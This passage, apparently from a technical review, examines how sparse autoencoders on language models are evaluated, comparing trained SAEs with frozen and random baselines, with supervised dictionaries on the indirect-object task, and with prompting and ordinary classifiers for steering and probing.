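They concluded that these baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", citing scores of 0.87 against 0.90 on auto-interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, the test of editing one fact without disturbing others. The results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160, show where most of these figures come from:

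| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but does badly on RAVEL. The soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on RAVEL and 0.87 on auto-interpretability but is well behind on probing, especially with five latents. The frozen decoder also benefits somewhat from the data, because its random directions have the same covariance as real activations. With directions drawn uniformly, its explained variance falls to 0.430 and its one-latent probing score to 0.669.

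Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison with JumpReLU SAEs, on a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama 3 8B, with three seeds each. For each metric, this gave 30 comparisons between a trained SAE and a frozen one. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on one-latent probing and in 20 on RAVEL. Three seeds are too few to detect modest differences reliably, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the two SAEs were equally good.

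"Match" is therefore too strong a word, but several of the gaps are small enough to be a concern. At layer 12, a JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.702 on one-latent probing, and the trained version scored 0.704. At layer 19, the trained SAEs had a clearer lead, at about 0.81 compared with 0.76 or less.

The RAVEL ties outside layer 12 are weak evidence that frozen SAEs perform as well as trained ones. In those layers, the trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the frozen ones between 0.48 and 0.52. Half of a RAVEL score comes from leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The trained SAEs scored barely above that, so a baseline could nearly match them with edits that had no effect.

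### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The soft-frozen decoder produces the most striking results, so it matters how random it is. Korznikov and colleagues chose it after noticing that a JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80, out of an eventual 0.86, in the first 5% of training, while most of its decoder directions were still close to their starting points. They suspected that SAEs get most of their performance from tiny adjustments to random directions. They also calculated that the probability of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any of the SAE's 73,728 latents is less than $10^{-315}$.

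That calculation is about reaching a cosine of 1 with the feature, and a latent can be useful well short of that. A short calculation that is not in their paper shows how far it can get. At the limit of the constraint, a decoder direction of length 1 has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is a perpendicular direction that training is free to choose. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between $r$ and any particular feature is typically about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$, so the two are almost perpendicular. Training can therefore point $u$ almost straight at the feature, which gives $d$ a cosine of about 0.6 with it. That is about 30 times the chance level. Even the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.09.

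A cosine of 0.6 would not have counted as recovering a feature in the synthetic experiment, where the threshold was 0.8. But it is a large amount of learning for a baseline that is supposed to have almost none. Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter constraints on the BatchTopK SAE, and their results are informative when set beside those for the uniformly random frozen decoder:

| Minimum cosine with random start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
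|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | – | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasize how little the probing and RAVEL scores fall as the minimum rises from 0.80 to 0.95. But the RAVEL score drops sharply in the bottom row, where the decoder can't learn at all. RAVEL therefore seems to depend on learned directions, although a fairly small learned component provides most of the benefit. The probing score does not drop sharply there.

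### Which tests notice a broken SAE

Sparse probing depends only on the latents' values, and auto-interpretability depends only on when latents are active. The encoder determines both. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a fully trained encoder, so on these two tests it is closer to an ordinary SAE than to a random one. An SAE with a frozen encoder is the more relevant control, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on auto-interpretability, where guessing scores 0.5. Its one-latent probing score was 0.638, about what SAEBench found for a single raw entry of the activation.

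Chanin separated the two halves more cleanly by damaging an SAE after training. Starting from a public Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, Chanin made one copy with the decoder directions shuffled among the latents, so that each latent still responded to the same text but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. For another copy, Chanin replaced all the weights with random ones and tuned the threshold to keep L0 the same. Chanin ran six tests on each, using smaller versions of some of them to save computation:

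| Test | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP top-10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder makes the SAE useless for reconstructing or editing activations, but its scores on both forms of probing and on auto-interpretability stay the same. Good scores on these tests are therefore no evidence that a latent's decoder direction matches the latent's description. This matters when steering a model by adding that direction to its activations.

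The fully random SAE scored lower than the trained one on all six tests, although the gap on TPP is small relative to that test's noise. Its auto-interpretability score of 0.694 is about what a judge would get by always answering "no". It still scored 0.744 on probing. Each random latent measures the activation along an arbitrary direction, and with 16,000 latents to choose from, the evaluator can usually find five that correlate with the label. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoder got a similar 0.731 with five latents. The realistic floor for this test is therefore closer to 0.74 than to 0.5, which makes the trained SAE's 0.858 much less impressive.

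SCR detected both kinds of damage, even though Chanin's synthetic experiments showed that it can rank a perfect SAE below mediocre ones. A metric that fails a null test has a clear problem, but one that passes may still compare working SAEs poorly.

### Narrower claims in the later versions

The claims in both papers became more cautious during revision. In the January 2025 version of their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues took their results as a sign that SAEs provide limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In the 2026 version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they describe the usual metrics as useful but insufficient, and explicitly deny that SAEs on trained models fail to find meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that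 current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In their ICML 2026 abstract, they conclude instead that current metrics can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

The evidence better supports the narrower claims. Token entropy and board-game tests separate trained networks from random ones, and trained SAEs usually beat frozen ones, though sometimes only slightly.

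Korznikov and colleagues now recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three frozen baselines on the same data, use several seeds where possible, and report the gap between the new SAE and the baselines separately for each metric. In their setup, each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU, so training all three baselines once would add about a day and a half, while Chanin's shuffled decoder needs no training.

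## Comparing sparse autoencoders with supervised methods on real tasks

Randomized controls give a baseline for an SAE's scores, and labelled data can give something closer to an upper limit. If researchers know which concepts matter for a task, they can use labels to compute directions for those concepts, then see how close an SAE comes without labels. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) did this for one skill of GPT-2 Small in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*.

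### A dictionary made from labels

The skill is working out who receives something. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had traced this skill to 26 attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Roughly, some heads detect which name appears twice, others pass this information on, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

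Makelov and colleagues described each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John) and which of the two comes first. They then computed a direction for every value of every attribute by averaging. For Mary as indirect object (IO), it is

$$u_{\text{IO=Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{IO = Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[x]$$

where $x$ is the activation at one of the heads. The subject and the word order vary independently of the indirect object in this data, so their effects average out. Any activation is then approximately the overall average plus three directions:

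$$x \approx \mathbb{E}[x] + u_{\text{IO=Mary}} + u_{\text{S=John}} + u_{\text{Mary first}}$$

The full set of directions is a supervised dictionary. It works like an SAE decoder with three active latents, except that each direction always has the same strength. To make the model treat Mike as the indirect object, researchers subtract the Mary direction and add the Mike direction.

### Three tests on one task

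Makelov and colleagues trained some SAEs on prompts from this task and some on general web text. They compared both kinds with the supervised dictionary in three ways.

They began with whether the reconstructions contain what the model needs. To test sufficiency, they replaced the activations in a group of heads with reconstructions and measured the logit difference, which is how much more log-probability the model gives "Mary" than "John" (normally about 3.3). To test necessity, they removed the reconstruction and kept only the average activation plus whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. If those leftovers contain nothing useful, the model should do as badly as it does with the average alone:

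$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|D_{\text{left}} - D_{\text{mean}}|}{|D_{\text{normal}} - D_{\text{mean}}|}$$

Here $D$ is the logit difference in each condition. If it is 3.3 normally, 0.3 with the average and 0.9 with the leftovers, the score is 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8. The supervised dictionary did well on both measures. The task SAEs were clearly worse but still usable, and most recovered over 80% of the logit difference. The general-text SAEs did notably worse than the task SAEs.

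The second test used SAE latents to edit an activation, for example to change "Mary" to "Mike". Nobody knows in advance which latents stand for "Mary", so the evaluator runs the SAE on activations from the original prompt and from a copy with "Mike" replacing "Mary". A search then picks a few latents to remove from the first activation and a few to add from the second, to get as close as possible to the real activation for the Mike prompt. The edit succeeds if the model predicts the same next token as it does with that real activation.

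The evaluator also measures how much of the original reconstruction the edit removes. Without this check, an SAE with one latent for each of the roughly 93,000 combinations of names and order could make any edit by swapping a single latent, without separating the names and order into different latents.

Supervised edits, which swap one direction for another, matched the real activation's prediction more than 80% of the time. Edits with task SAEs worked for the word order and, to a small extent, the indirect object, but required changing more latents. The results for the subject were mostly uninformative, because the prediction was often right without any edit. Edits with general-text SAEs often needed 32 or more changes to have a clear effect. Most of these SAEs had only 2 to 12 active latents per token on ordinary text, so edits of that size come close to replacing the whole reconstruction.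 General-text SAEs did about as well as task SAEs with frozen random decoders, which ordinary task SAEs easily beat.

For the third test, Makelov and colleagues looked for a description of each latent in terms of the attributes, such as "the indirect object is Mary". They scored descriptions by

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where precision $P$ is the share of the latent's active prompts that fit the description, and recall $R$ is the share of fitting prompts on which the latent is active. An F1 of 0.8 guarantees that both are at least 0.67. Many latents in both kinds of SAE had descriptions that scored above 0.8, and these generally agreed with what earlier research had found about each head. In the task SAEs, keeping only the latents with scores of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance.

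These F1 scores are somewhat generous, however, because a description could list up to 10 names, or 30 for general-text SAEs, and the evaluator chose the names that fit best. A latent for 20 assorted names may score well even if nobody would have proposed that group as a concept. Makelov and colleagues suspect that their SAEs mostly represented names through small, overlapping groups.

### Occlusion and over-splitting

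One attention head represents both the indirect object's name and the subject's name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. But when Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on this head, they found latents with an F1 of at least 0.5 for up to 85% of the indirect objects and never more than 10% of the subjects. They call this feature occlusion, and it held across a wide range of SAE sizes and sparsity penalties. The supervised directions for indirect objects are slightly longer than those for subjects, so reconstructing them reduces an SAE's error more. When the researchers shrank the indirect-object directions, more subject latents appeared.

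The SAEs also had the opposite problem, over-splitting. Word order has only two values, but the SAEs used ten or more latents for it, each active on a small set of prompts with nothing obvious in common. Makelov and colleagues reproduced this with toy data drawn from two overlapping clouds of points. An SAE with many randomly initialized latents reached a lower loss than an ideal SAE with one latent per cloud, whatever the sparsity penalty and even with unlimited data. More training data won't necessarily fix over-splitting, because the loss can favor it.

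As with the missing features in the synthetic tests, reconstruction scores would not reveal either problem.

### A better result with better SAEs

The earlier 2024 paper had not tuned its SAEs much. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024) followed up with newer SAE designs and selected SAEs more carefully. For each location in the model, Makelov compared 56 combinations of training checkpoint and sparsity penalty and kept the SAE whose edits came closest to the real activations. Each edit could exchange only two latents, as in the supervised case. A post on the same experiments, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024), gives more detail.

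Gated SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary, and TopK SAEs with three active latents did even better in most cases. Choosing latents by their descriptions, rather than by what worked for each prompt, made the edits noticeably worse. Sparsity predicted good edits better than the recovered logit difference did.

The claim that these SAEs "match supervised features" needs some qualification. They were trained only on prompts from this task. The search for good SAEs used the same kind of edited prompts as the test, and the number of active latents was set to three because the task was known to have three attributes. The follow-up shows that an SAE can separate the attributes, but someone with an off-the-shelf SAE and no labels would not have these advantages.

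The final version of *Towards Principled Evaluations* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) added two smaller tasks. In the first, GPT-2 Small had to complete a year so that it was later than the one in the prompt. Exchanging two latents of a task SAE gave the intended prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit. The second task used a tiny model that writes children's stories, with TopK SAEs trained on the same collection of stories as the model. Changing up to eight latents still worked less well than using the supervised directions.

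All of these tasks use fill-in-the-blank sentences and small models. Researchers also choose the attributes themselves. Makelov and colleagues checked that theirs fit the model's activations, and found that a set that sounds just as natural, the first, second and third names in the prompt, fit poorly. But other sets of attributes could fit as well as theirs, and an SAE that used one of those would score lower for it.

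### Do interpretable SAEs steer better?

SAEs offer many directions for steering a model's output toward a concept, but early results were mixed. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, a 2024 research note from Google DeepMind, Conmy and Nanda found a single latent for anger that improved on an existing steering vector for GPT-2 XL. When steering toward weddings, the SAE's reconstruction of the steering vector worked slightly worse than the original.

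SAEBench had already found that better reconstruction does not reliably bring better scores elsewhere. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether interpretability scores are a better guide to steering. They trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity on each of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B). Interpretability was the SAEBench auto-interpretability score. For steering, they used the scoring from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which a language model rates each steered response from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept ($C$), follows the instruction ($I$) and reads fluently ($F$). The three ratings combine into a harmonic mean:

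$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give an overall score of 1.2, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A response that is all about cake but ignores the user's question therefore scores zero.

Across the 90 SAEs, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between interpretability and steering was 0.298. This means that in a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and slightly negative among some of the densest, but each of those groups had only 15 SAEs.

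These scores come from latents picked at random, and many latents have little effect on the output. Wang and colleagues therefore tried two ways of selecting latents that affect it more. To compute the output score (from Arad and colleagues, 2025), they amplify a latent and check whether the tokens that its direction should promote become more likely. In their own method, they also amplify the latent, but measure how much the model's confidence in its top prediction changes, up or down.

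| Latents used for steering | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Both methods raised the steering score a lot, which supports the claim by Arad and colleagues that SAEs steer much better with the right latents. The abstract's figure of a 52.52% improvement over the output score is misleading because it is the gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. By the averages in the table, the newer method beats the output score by 13% to 41%, though it did worse in three of the 15 combinations of model and design. The best average steering score is only about 0.4 out of 2.

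After selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is "at best irrelevant" for the latents that steer best. But the interpretability score in this comparison is still for the whole SAE, not the selected latents.

The study therefore shows that an SAE's average interpretability poorly predicts how well its best latents steer. It doesn't show whether those latents are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues also tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the best-scoring group, which adds noise and could weaken any correlation.

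### Steering against prompting

A low steering score matters more if a simpler method does better. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) summarizes the original AxBench results, in which prompting the model to work a concept such as baseball into its answer did much better than SAEs. SAEs also did worse than LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that poorly chosen and poorly labelled latents were a large part of the problem. In place of descriptions written by a language model, they used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics. They matched latents to tags in three steps:

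1. For each post, compute the share of tokens on which a latent is active, and predict the tag if that share passes a threshold.
2. Score each pairing of latent and tag with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is.
3. Drop rare tags and latents with a low output score, then keep the 50 best pairs.

They also tuned the steering strength for each latent separately, whereas AxBench used the same strength for all latents. On Gemma-2-9B, latents from several forums then steered about as well as the published LoRA result. Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, so latents that matched a tag well usually also pushed the text toward the tag's topic. This is some evidence that a good description can identify what a latent does, despite the weak correlation in the 90-SAE study.

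Prompting still did better overall, and the comparison with LoRA is imperfect because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting also improved on the new topics, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to work with than a typical machine-written description, so LoRA might have improved too. Their method also picks the 50 topics that the SAE represents best, whereas a user usually starts with a topic and needs a latent for it.

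Prompting is arguably an unfair baseline for SAEs, because developers train these models to follow instructions. This is a good reason not to treat AxBench as a verdict on whether SAEs find real features, but it doesn't give someone who only wants the model to talk about baseball a reason to use an SAE.

### Probing against ordinary classifiers

The 113 datasets in sae-probes were originally used in a study of whether SAEs improve on standard classifiers. The tasks were deliberately varied, and one was to tell whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. On Gemma-2-9B, the study compared classifiers trained on the 16 or 128 most relevant latents with five standard methods, such as logistic regression, applied to the raw activations.

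They first picked the best standard method for each dataset using validation data. Then they added the SAE classifiers to the options, picked again, and measured the change in performance on test data. This change shows how much a practitioner would gain from having SAEs available, which is more useful than a head-to-head average.

They expected SAEs to lose when data was plentiful, because a reconstruction discards some information. They hoped SAEs would help when training data was scarce or otherwise difficult, since a few meaningful latents should be easier to learn from than thousands of raw numbers. They found no advantage there either, and newer SAE designs were not significantly better than older ones.

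SAE classifiers lost much of an apparent gain when they were compared with a stronger baseline. Letting them use every token in a text, instead of only the last, raised the share of datasets on which they won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the standard classifiers were still using only the last token. When the baseline could also use the whole text, the SAE classifiers' share fell to 8.7%.

The experiment used one layer for all the tasks, which may have hurt SAEs more than the baselines. If the model represents a concept cleanly only at another layer, an ordinary classifier can still combine many weak signals, but a classifier restricted to a few SAE latents cannot. This could explain some of the cases where SAEs did worse, though probably not all of them.

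### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

All these comparisons start with an already named concept. Defenders of SAEs argue that the comparisons therefore miss the main purpose of SAEs, which is to show researchers what a model represents when they don't know what to look for. Training a classifier for deception requires examples of deception, and writing a steering prompt requires naming the topic. Even an SAE that recovered every feature perfectly might perform worse than a classifier on a human-chosen label if the model has no single feature for that label.

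The name-prediction task is a small example that supports this argument. Makelov and colleagues found details in their latents that were missing from the earlier account of the task, such as one head with many latents for the gender associated with a name. Another latent responded to indirect objects starting with "E". On general web text, it was active just before words starting with "E" and made such words more likely. A supervised dictionary for the three attributes has no separate direction for either pattern. But Makelov and colleagues describe their evidence on general text as anecdotal, and they already understood this task unusually well.

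The probing researchers came closer to a real test when they used latents to look for faults in datasets. In a dataset of sentences labelled for grammar, one latent picked out ungrammatical sentences that had been labelled as correct. In another dataset, latents showed that the AI-written texts ended in a period more often than the human ones, so a classifier could tell them apart without learning anything about writing style. The researchers found the same faults when they examined logistic regression closely, but the SAE made them easier to spot, partly because public tools for browsing latents already existed.

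Saving time is a real benefit, but a smaller one than finding something that other methods would miss. The newer steering studies don't settle whether SAEs can do that. Jørgensen and Hansen need tagged data to label their latents, and Wang and colleagues expect SAE descriptions to help with jobs such as filtering training data but did not test this. A direct test would give two teams the same model or dataset with hidden faults, let only one team use an SAE, and compare how many faults each finds in a fixed time.
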